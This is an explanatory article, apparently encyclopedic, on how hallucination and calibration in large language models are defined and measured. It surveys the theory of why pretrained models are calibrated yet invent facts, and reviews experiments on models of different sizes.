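# Hallucination and calibration trends across successive frontier model generations

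## What counts as a hallucination and how confidence is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. All of them sometimes produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. A related property, calibration, is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, each new generation of models has done better than the last on most tests of ability. It is harder to tell whether each has also hallucinated less or become better calibrated, partly because researchers measure both properties in several ways and the results do not always agree.

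### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. None of the sentences are labeled true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model gets only examples of fluent text, so it learns regular patterns such as spelling far more reliably than arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday.

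This stage produces a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the largest base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote "George W. Bush", then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and, eventually, the rights of plant breeders.

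Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, and Lambert describes three methods for doing this. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference tuning, raters compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newest method rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, for example on a maths problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the first two methods to make InstructGPT from GPT-3 without changing the architecture.

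Post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training for a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Post-training still strongly influences how the model answers, including how sure it sounds and whether it ever declines. The Olmo team also released the model's intermediate versions, so outsiders can test it at each stage.

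### Errors, abstentions and supplied documents

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and all of the titles and years were wrong.

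A model that replies "I don't know" has abstained, meaning it declined to give a specific answer, and this does not count as a hallucination. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with grading rules that separate wrong answers from abstentions. One example asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" counts as wrong, while advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, with the hedge "not totally sure", also counts as wrong. This is stricter than the definition above, since a hedged guess is not quite a statement of fact.

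Other errors concern a document that the user has supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as an answer that contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text, and an extrinsic one as an answer that has no support in the training data. In one of its examples, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" gives the true location but still hallucinates, because the task was to report what the document states. A model can therefore do well at summarizing and badly at closed-book questions, which it must answer from training alone, or the other way round.

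Bang and colleagues also argue that an outdated answer is not a hallucination. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is false but faithful to what the model learned. The distinction is reasonable and matters for choosing a remedy, because more recent data would fix the Olympics answer but do little for an invented bookshop. However, the distinction is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders cannot search their training data. Most tests check answers against real-world facts and count outdated ones as errors.

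A long answer, such as a biography, may contain dozens of separate claims. Factual precision is the share of those claims that evidence supports. A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, court case or other source that does not exist.

### Four measures from one set of answers

Suppose a test sorts every reply as right, wrong or declined. Researchers then have at least four ways to turn the counts into a score for hallucination:

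- Error rate = wrong ÷ all questions.
- Errors per attempt = wrong ÷ (right + wrong).
- Guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined).
- Penalized score = (right − *p* × wrong) ÷ all questions, where *p* is the number of points that a wrong answer costs.

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a version of this figure as its "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines that version, which also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. A hallucination rate of 90% on this measure means that the model gave a wrong answer to 90% of the questions it did not get fully right, not that 90% of its answers were false.

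In September 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Errors per attempt | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
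| Guessing rate | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |
| Points per 100 questions, *p* = 1 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, *p* = 3 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 24 − 225 = −201 |

On accuracy the older model is slightly ahead. On everything else the newer one is, but by very different margins. Its error rate is about a third of o4-mini's, and so is its guessing rate. Its errors per attempt fell much less, and when it did choose to answer it was still wrong more than half the time. Most of the improvement came from declining. Per hundred questions, o4-mini made 51 more attempts than its successor and had two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones to show for them. (The subtraction is loose, since the two models need not have been right on the same questions.)

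How much a wrong answer should cost depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The reason is simple arithmetic. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero, the score for declining, exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives 9. For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.

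The choice of penalty hardly matters for the two OpenAI models. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.04, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%, so on these figures only a user content with answers that have less than a 4% chance of being right should prefer o4-mini. However, many published tests use a penalty of zero, so declining to answer scores no better than answering wrongly.

None of these measures works well alone, and the error figures need to be reported alongside accuracy. A model that declined every question would have an error rate and a guessing rate of zero. Its penalized score would also be zero, which is higher than the score of either model in the table at either penalty. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own index, which uses a penalty of 1. A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested.

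### Calibration

Right, wrong and declined are all-or-nothing grades. Calibration concerns degrees of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence, then plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

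Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where *M* is the number of bins, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* the total. Take an invented model that answers ten questions:

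| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.16 with ten bins of equal width, which keep the three groups separate. With only two bins, one for each half of the scale, the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 share a bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75 because one group's overconfidence cancels the other's underconfidence, so the ECE drops to 0.04 for the same answers. The number of bins also affects the ECE on real data, though less dramatically. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice exam differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between ten bins and twenty.

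The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* in each answer and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The invented model scores 0.176, and its one wrong answer at 0.9 confidence accounts for 0.81 of the 1.76 sum, or nearly half.

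A model can be perfectly calibrated and mostly wrong. If it gives every answer a confidence of 30% and gets three of ten right, its ECE is zero and its error rate is 70%. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 100% and gets nine of ten right has an ECE of 0.10. Most people would prefer the second model, which also has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.21, where lower is better). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

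AUROC measures that missing ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten invented answers score 0.75, and a model with the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5, no better than chance. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Confidence that the models stated in words had a lower ECE than confidence from repeated sampling (0.037 against 0.070), but repeated sampling had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) because it separated right answers from wrong ones far more sharply.

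Research groups also calculate calibration error differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions into each bin and, for multiple-choice questions, scores only the option that the model rates most likely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses bins of equal width and scores all four options. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another may therefore be due entirely to the method of calculation. Comparisons within a single study are safer, such as the calibration penalty, which is the rise in calibration error from a pretrained model to its post-trained version.

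### Three sources of a confidence figure

All these formulas take a confidence figure as given. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes three common ways to get one for a language model: probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized.

On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model assigns to the token "B" is a natural measure of its confidence in option B. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows. The probability of a given meaning is also split among its different wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which have the same meaning but different probabilities.

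Token-based confidence in an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. The average token-based confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of the twenty combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

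Scoring confidence by agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and matched the replies as text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead group replies by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. They use the spread across groups to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. The method cannot catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception from its training data, because agreement on the false answer would be near 100%.

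Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is. It works on any model and almost any task, but it is coarse. *Rescaling confidence* finds that most replies on a scale of 0 to 100 fall on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. P(True) is a hybrid method that prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

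The three can disagree for the same model. Ordinary users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. A model may assign an answer a probability of 30% and still write it as plain fact, so the reader gets no warning even if the model's token probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### The models

The research covers about six years of models, from a handful of companies and institutes.

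| Years | Main models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | GPT-3 and InstructGPT (OpenAI); Anthropic's research models | Post-training turned base models into assistants |
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (OpenAI); Llama 2 (Meta) | Chat assistants reached the general public |
| 2024 | GPT-4o and o1-preview (OpenAI); Claude 3 and 3.5 (Anthropic); Llama 3 (Meta) | o1-preview was an early reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering |
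| 2025 | o4-mini and GPT-5 (OpenAI); Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic); Gemini 2.5 (Google); Qwen3 (Alibaba); Gemma 3 (Google); Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Reasoning became common in both commercial and downloadable models |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI); Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic); Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | All three had successors by the end of the year |

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo are open-weight families, which anyone can download, so researchers can read their token probabilities and, where the developer also released the base model, compare it with the finished assistant. For commercial models, researchers often have only the text of the replies, so they rely on repeated sampling or stated confidence. The companies themselves publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including the three from 2026 in the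 table, and found dozens of test results in each but no measure of calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include a calibration measure.

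## What theory predicts about calibration and error

Mathematical work on language models gives reasons to expect both good calibration and false statements from pretraining, based on much the same premise. According to a separate argument, false statements survive post-training because of how researchers grade models. None of this work is meant to forecast a trend across generations, but the arguments have different implications for newer models.

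### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper".

Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% to a certain kind of continuation, and the continuation follows only 60% of the time. Treating everything else as a single alternative, its average loss in those places is

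$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

A probability of 60% would have given a loss of 0.673. So a crude rule that changes every 70% output to 60% would improve the model without any new knowledge of the subject.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts its probabilities based only on their values can lower its expected loss. If calibration is off anywhere, replacing each predicted probability with the observed frequency lowers the loss. When calibration is perfect, the two are already equal, so no such adjustment can help.

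An approximate version also holds. For squared loss, the square of the smoothed calibration error, which needs no bins, is at most the amount of loss that a gentle adjustment could remove. An error of 0.1 therefore means some gentle adjustment would cut the squared loss by at least 0.01.

The argument that training actually finds these adjustments is heuristic. Low loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression reaches the lowest loss it can and is still badly calibrated, because its fixed S-shaped curve cannot represent the correction it needs. A deep network can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that a well-trained network already makes these corrections, but they prove this only for an idealized training procedure that also penalizes complexity.

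The loss that matters for calibration is the loss on new data. Older image classifiers, including those that Guo and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated in 2017, fitted small training sets so closely that their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new data. Developers often train language models with a single pass over an enormous corpus, so the two losses are nearly the same.

### From tokens to meanings

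This covers multiple-choice answers, where one token is the whole reply. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to free-form answers. They group possible replies by meaning and take the probability of the most likely meaning as the model's confidence. Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a full proof.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its favored answer by 0.643, then rescaling the total to 1, corrects its confidence to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

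The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that the model could easily learn. A related theorem about families of small networks partly supports this assumption. The assumption also has to hold on each set of test questions separately, not just on the training text as a whole.

The remaining step asks when an adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely final answer it must already change the probabilities of the first token. Working through the algebra, the adjusted probability of each token is proportional to

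$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[(1-g) + 0.643\,g\bigr],$$

where *g* is the probability that the reply will end up meaning Paris if that token comes next. "Lyon" has a *g* near 0 and keeps its weight, "Paris" has a *g* near 1 and loses about a third, and "The" falls somewhere between. The factor 0.643 itself depends on the starting confidence of 70%. The model therefore has to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything. (It needn't know which answer is correct.) Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these predictions, a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities. They do not prove that training will find that circuit, and they label their overall claim heuristic, although their measurements mostly agree with it.

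The argument does not tie calibration to a model's size or release date, so a pretrained model of any generation should be calibrated on questions it can answer straight away. On a hard maths problem worked out in a chain of thought, the model usually cannot predict its final answer in advance, so the mechanism fails. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on human preferences or rewards, which, unlike instruction tuning on example answers, does not use the pretraining loss. As reward training and long reasoning have become common, the argument covers less of what users see.

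### Why a model that matches its text must invent some facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines calibration by comparing what a model writes with what people write, rather than comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Among the statements that a calibrated model produces with probability *z*, the average frequency in real text is also *z*. A model could fail this test and still have confidence that matches its accuracy perfectly, for instance by answering only what it knows and declining everything else.

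Their setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day, so a model cannot use a rule to infer the ones it has not seen.

If 250,000 of a million posts about lunches each describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the collection, the share seen once is 25%. Alan Turing's wartime idea, published by I. J. Good in 1953, was that this share also estimates the probability that the next post will describe a lunch absent from the collection. This works because the two quantities are almost identical for rare facts. Across *n* documents, a fact that appears in any given document with probability *q* contributes an expected $q(1-q)^{n-1}$ to the share seen once and $q(1-q)^n$ to the probability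 of meeting an unseen fact.

So about a quarter of new posts will describe unseen lunches, and a model that matches the text must describe unseen lunches about a quarter of the time. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that quarter is invention. With 99% probability over training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

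If false lunches outnumber true ones by a million to one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.25 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 24%. The 0.25 is the share of posts whose lunch appears only once, not the share of distinct lunches. If the other 750,000 posts describe 50,000 lunches, 83% of distinct lunches appear only once, but the bound still uses 25%.

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share seen once: it recites memorized facts the rest of the time and picks unseen statements at random for that share. (It would be a terrible language model, as they acknowledge.)

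The bound depends heavily on the assumption that, after training, no unseen statement looks more plausible than another. This fails if, for example, people eat predictably, because a model can then learn their habits and guess their meals well. If the assumption is only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, one error term grows with the corpus, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. Removing that term requires also assuming that unseen statements have the same expected frequency in text.

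Applying the bound to a real model is harder still. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, treated it as an equation and fitted a weight to each term, but the weights varied significantly with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They also note that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often cannot observe. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say the same study largely corroborates the relationship. Both descriptions can be right, but in that case the bound helps identify which facts are risky and cannot be used to calculate the hallucination rate of a model such as GPT-5.

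A larger corpus turns some facts seen once into facts seen twice, but it also adds new facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a long tail of rare items, the share seen once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Scale alone may therefore never remove this kind of error from pretrained models. By contrast, there is no statistical lower bound on fabricated citations, because authors, journals and indexes all repeat the titles of published papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of these fabrications, in which case larger models should produce fewer.

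### Writing as a harder form of judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 OpenAI paper whose penalty rule was described earlier, covers a wider range of errors. Its central idea is that to write only valid statements, a model must, in effect, be able to recognize them.

Imagine a test that mixes equal parts of valid statements, drawn from the training text, and errors, drawn at random. Let *V* be the number of possible valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. The language model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model would write it with probability above 1/*E*. The paper proves that

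$$\text{rate of errors in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{rate of misjudgments} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta,$$

where δ is the gap between how much real text and how much of the model's own writing falls above the cutoff.

The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgment in turn. An error that passes makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as much. If the valid statements that fail make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the test. When δ is small, about 20% of the model's writing also falls below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that writing, because the model writes each with probability at most 1/*E*, so the rest must be errors.

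A pretrained model should have a small δ because, if it put too much or too little of its total probability above the cutoff, rescaling would lower its loss. This is a weak requirement because it concerns a single cutoff, so a model could meet it and still have a high ECE.

The result also yields a version of the bound on arbitrary facts that allows for prompts and for training text containing "I don't know". This matters for birthdays, which the paper often uses as an example. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term of the 2023 bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, which would make the bound useless at its 99% level. The corresponding term in the newer theorem is 2/364. If 20% of a billion training examples concern birthdays mentioned once, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 18.9%, less δ. Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove this floor.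 A model that matches the text will decline to answer about as often as the text does, which may be much less often than it should.

Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is not one of the previous two words. If that sentence and its "He" version are equally common, the model's error rate must be at least one half. More recently, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the one D. Errors of this kind should become rarer as models improve, even while errors on one-off facts persist.

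### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. This has only partly worked, according to the OpenAI paper, because developers choose among models by their scores, and most scores reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention scores zero, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

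The proposed remedy is to state the previous section's penalty rule in the question itself. At a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it is 80% sure and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 if it is 70% sure. Awarding three quarters of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and the 2026 paper uses that form because it is easier to explain.

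Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on four leading models, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
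| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For three of the four models, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it would have lowered all four models' scores on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, it picked the better of two answers instead of declining. Stating a penalty of 1 also raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model could adjust its guessing to the penalty, but it didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

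This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence about why today's models guess. The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about accuracy, and the experiment did not vary how models were trained. Developers' pursuit of benchmark scores plausibly causes much of the remaining hallucination, but the paper asserts this more than it tests it. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

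If the incentive account is right, newer models could know more and still answer wrongly just as often when they don't know. A change in grading could make errors fall sharply between two models with similar knowledge, much like the drop from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction against the popular reading that mathematicians have proved hallucination unavoidable. OpenAI also rejects that reading, on the ground that models can abstain. The 2025 paper gives the trivial counterexample of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates. The bound permits this because the program's output does not match the distribution of human text, which makes δ large.

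*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the strongest claim of inevitability. It defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable "ground truth" function, then uses results from learning theory to show that no model can learn all such functions. Any model used as a general problem solver must therefore sometimes fail. Under this definition, "I don't know" presumably also counts as a hallucination whenever the true answer is something else. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't always give the right answer, but leaves open whether it must assert falsehoods.

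It also does not show how often the failures occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that a model will err on infinitely many inputs in the worst case, but argues that enough suitable training data can make the probability of encountering such an input as small as desired. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which applies to a corpus of a given size. If the world's facts stayed fixed while the corpus grew without limit, the share of unseen facts would shrink to zero, but in practice new one-off facts keep appearing.

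*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the obstacle to controlling hallucination is "structural rather than statistical" and arises from how a model combines its internal states. It also cites a 2025 proof by Karbasi and colleagues that automatic hallucination detection is impossible if the detector learns only from correct examples, but becomes possible once experts supply labeled errors. Pretraining on clean text would provide only correct examples, whereas post-training can provide both kinds.

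A model that abstains too readily avoids errors but is not useful, and theorists have found a similar tradeoff in what models generate. According to the OpenAI paper, Kalavasis and colleagues and, separately, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

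## Experiments on pretrained models of different sizes

The theory gives no reason for calibration to depend on a model's size. But in 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that their larger pretrained models were better calibrated, and other researchers soon treated this as an established result. Later tests mostly support the finding for multiple-choice questions, but not for short answers in the model's own words.

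### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered answers and used the probability a model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. On BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, calibration error fell as the models grew. The largest models were also well calibrated on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and on logic questions that they often got wrong.

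Calibration depended heavily on the prompt format. It was worse with BIG-bench's default format, in which an answer may run to several tokens, and better when the prompt included five solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty examples did not fix the problem. The ordinary format only requires a model to compare a few concrete options, which is easier than knowing whether any one of them is true.

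Models of different sizes often differ in their training data too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, avoided this problem by using Pythia, a family of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, every size scored only slightly above chance, yet the ECE fell with each increase in size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. A more modest reading is that they had stopped arbitrarily favoring particular answer letters, since a model with no knowledge of the answers is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of four options 25%. Calibration also improved steadily with size in Llama 2 and OPT, another open family from Meta, but not always in the original LLaMA models.

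### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell when an answer is right. They first showed the model proposed answers from existing tests, one at a time, and asked whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. It answered a trivia question, a maths problem or a programming task, then gave P(True), its probability that the answer was correct. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty solved examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but helped less in separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers.

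Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Answers that a model rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with size. But models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately. A stronger model may therefore make fewer mistakes and still be harder to check, because its remaining mistakes are more plausible.

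Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training only on trivia, the largest model separated trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion task its AUROC was 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, but this rose to 0.853 when the training also included that task. Larger models were better at applying the skill to new tasks, but their confidence on those tasks was often badly calibrated.

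### The next token in ordinary text

If pretraining removes easily corrected calibration errors, as the theory suggests, adjusting a finished model's probabilities should barely lower its loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* on 45 public pretrained models from four families. They fitted corrections on some recent web texts and scored them on others. Each correction could use the model's probabilities but not the text itself. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

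Size made little difference to calibration among these models. One correction, which uses two fitted numbers to adjust the probability of the likeliest token, lowered the loss of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model by 0.0176% and that of a model 200 times larger by 0.0178%. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that calibration improved with size among tiny models that predict one character at a time. A flexible correction lowered the loss by 0.007 to 0.009 bits per character at 0.8 million parameters and by less than 0.0004 bits at 170 million. Most of the improvement with size had occurred by about 20 million parameters. A small gain shows only that the chosen correction had little to fix, so these tests can miss other errors.

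In the Pythia experiments, ECE on ordinary text was below 0.1 at all eight sizes and differed little between the smallest and the largest. Size improved calibration more when the next token began the name of an entity in a Wikipedia passage, where the model needed to recall a fact. Zhu and colleagues also followed one Pythia model through training and found that its ECE on ordinary text settled at a low level early, while its accuracy kept rising. Good calibration on next-token prediction doesn't require much knowledge. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the context and always assigned each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

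### Short answers in the model's own words

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest test of free-form answers, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2), the trivia set TriviaQA, and SimpleQA. For each question, they gave the model five solved examples and sampled 50 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then grouped replies with the same meaning, using a separate language model for the trivia and factual questions and usually just matching the final answers for the maths problems.

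The model's confidence was the share of replies in the largest group, so 35 of 50 replies meaning "Paris" would give 70%. The model counted as right if the largest group had the correct answer.

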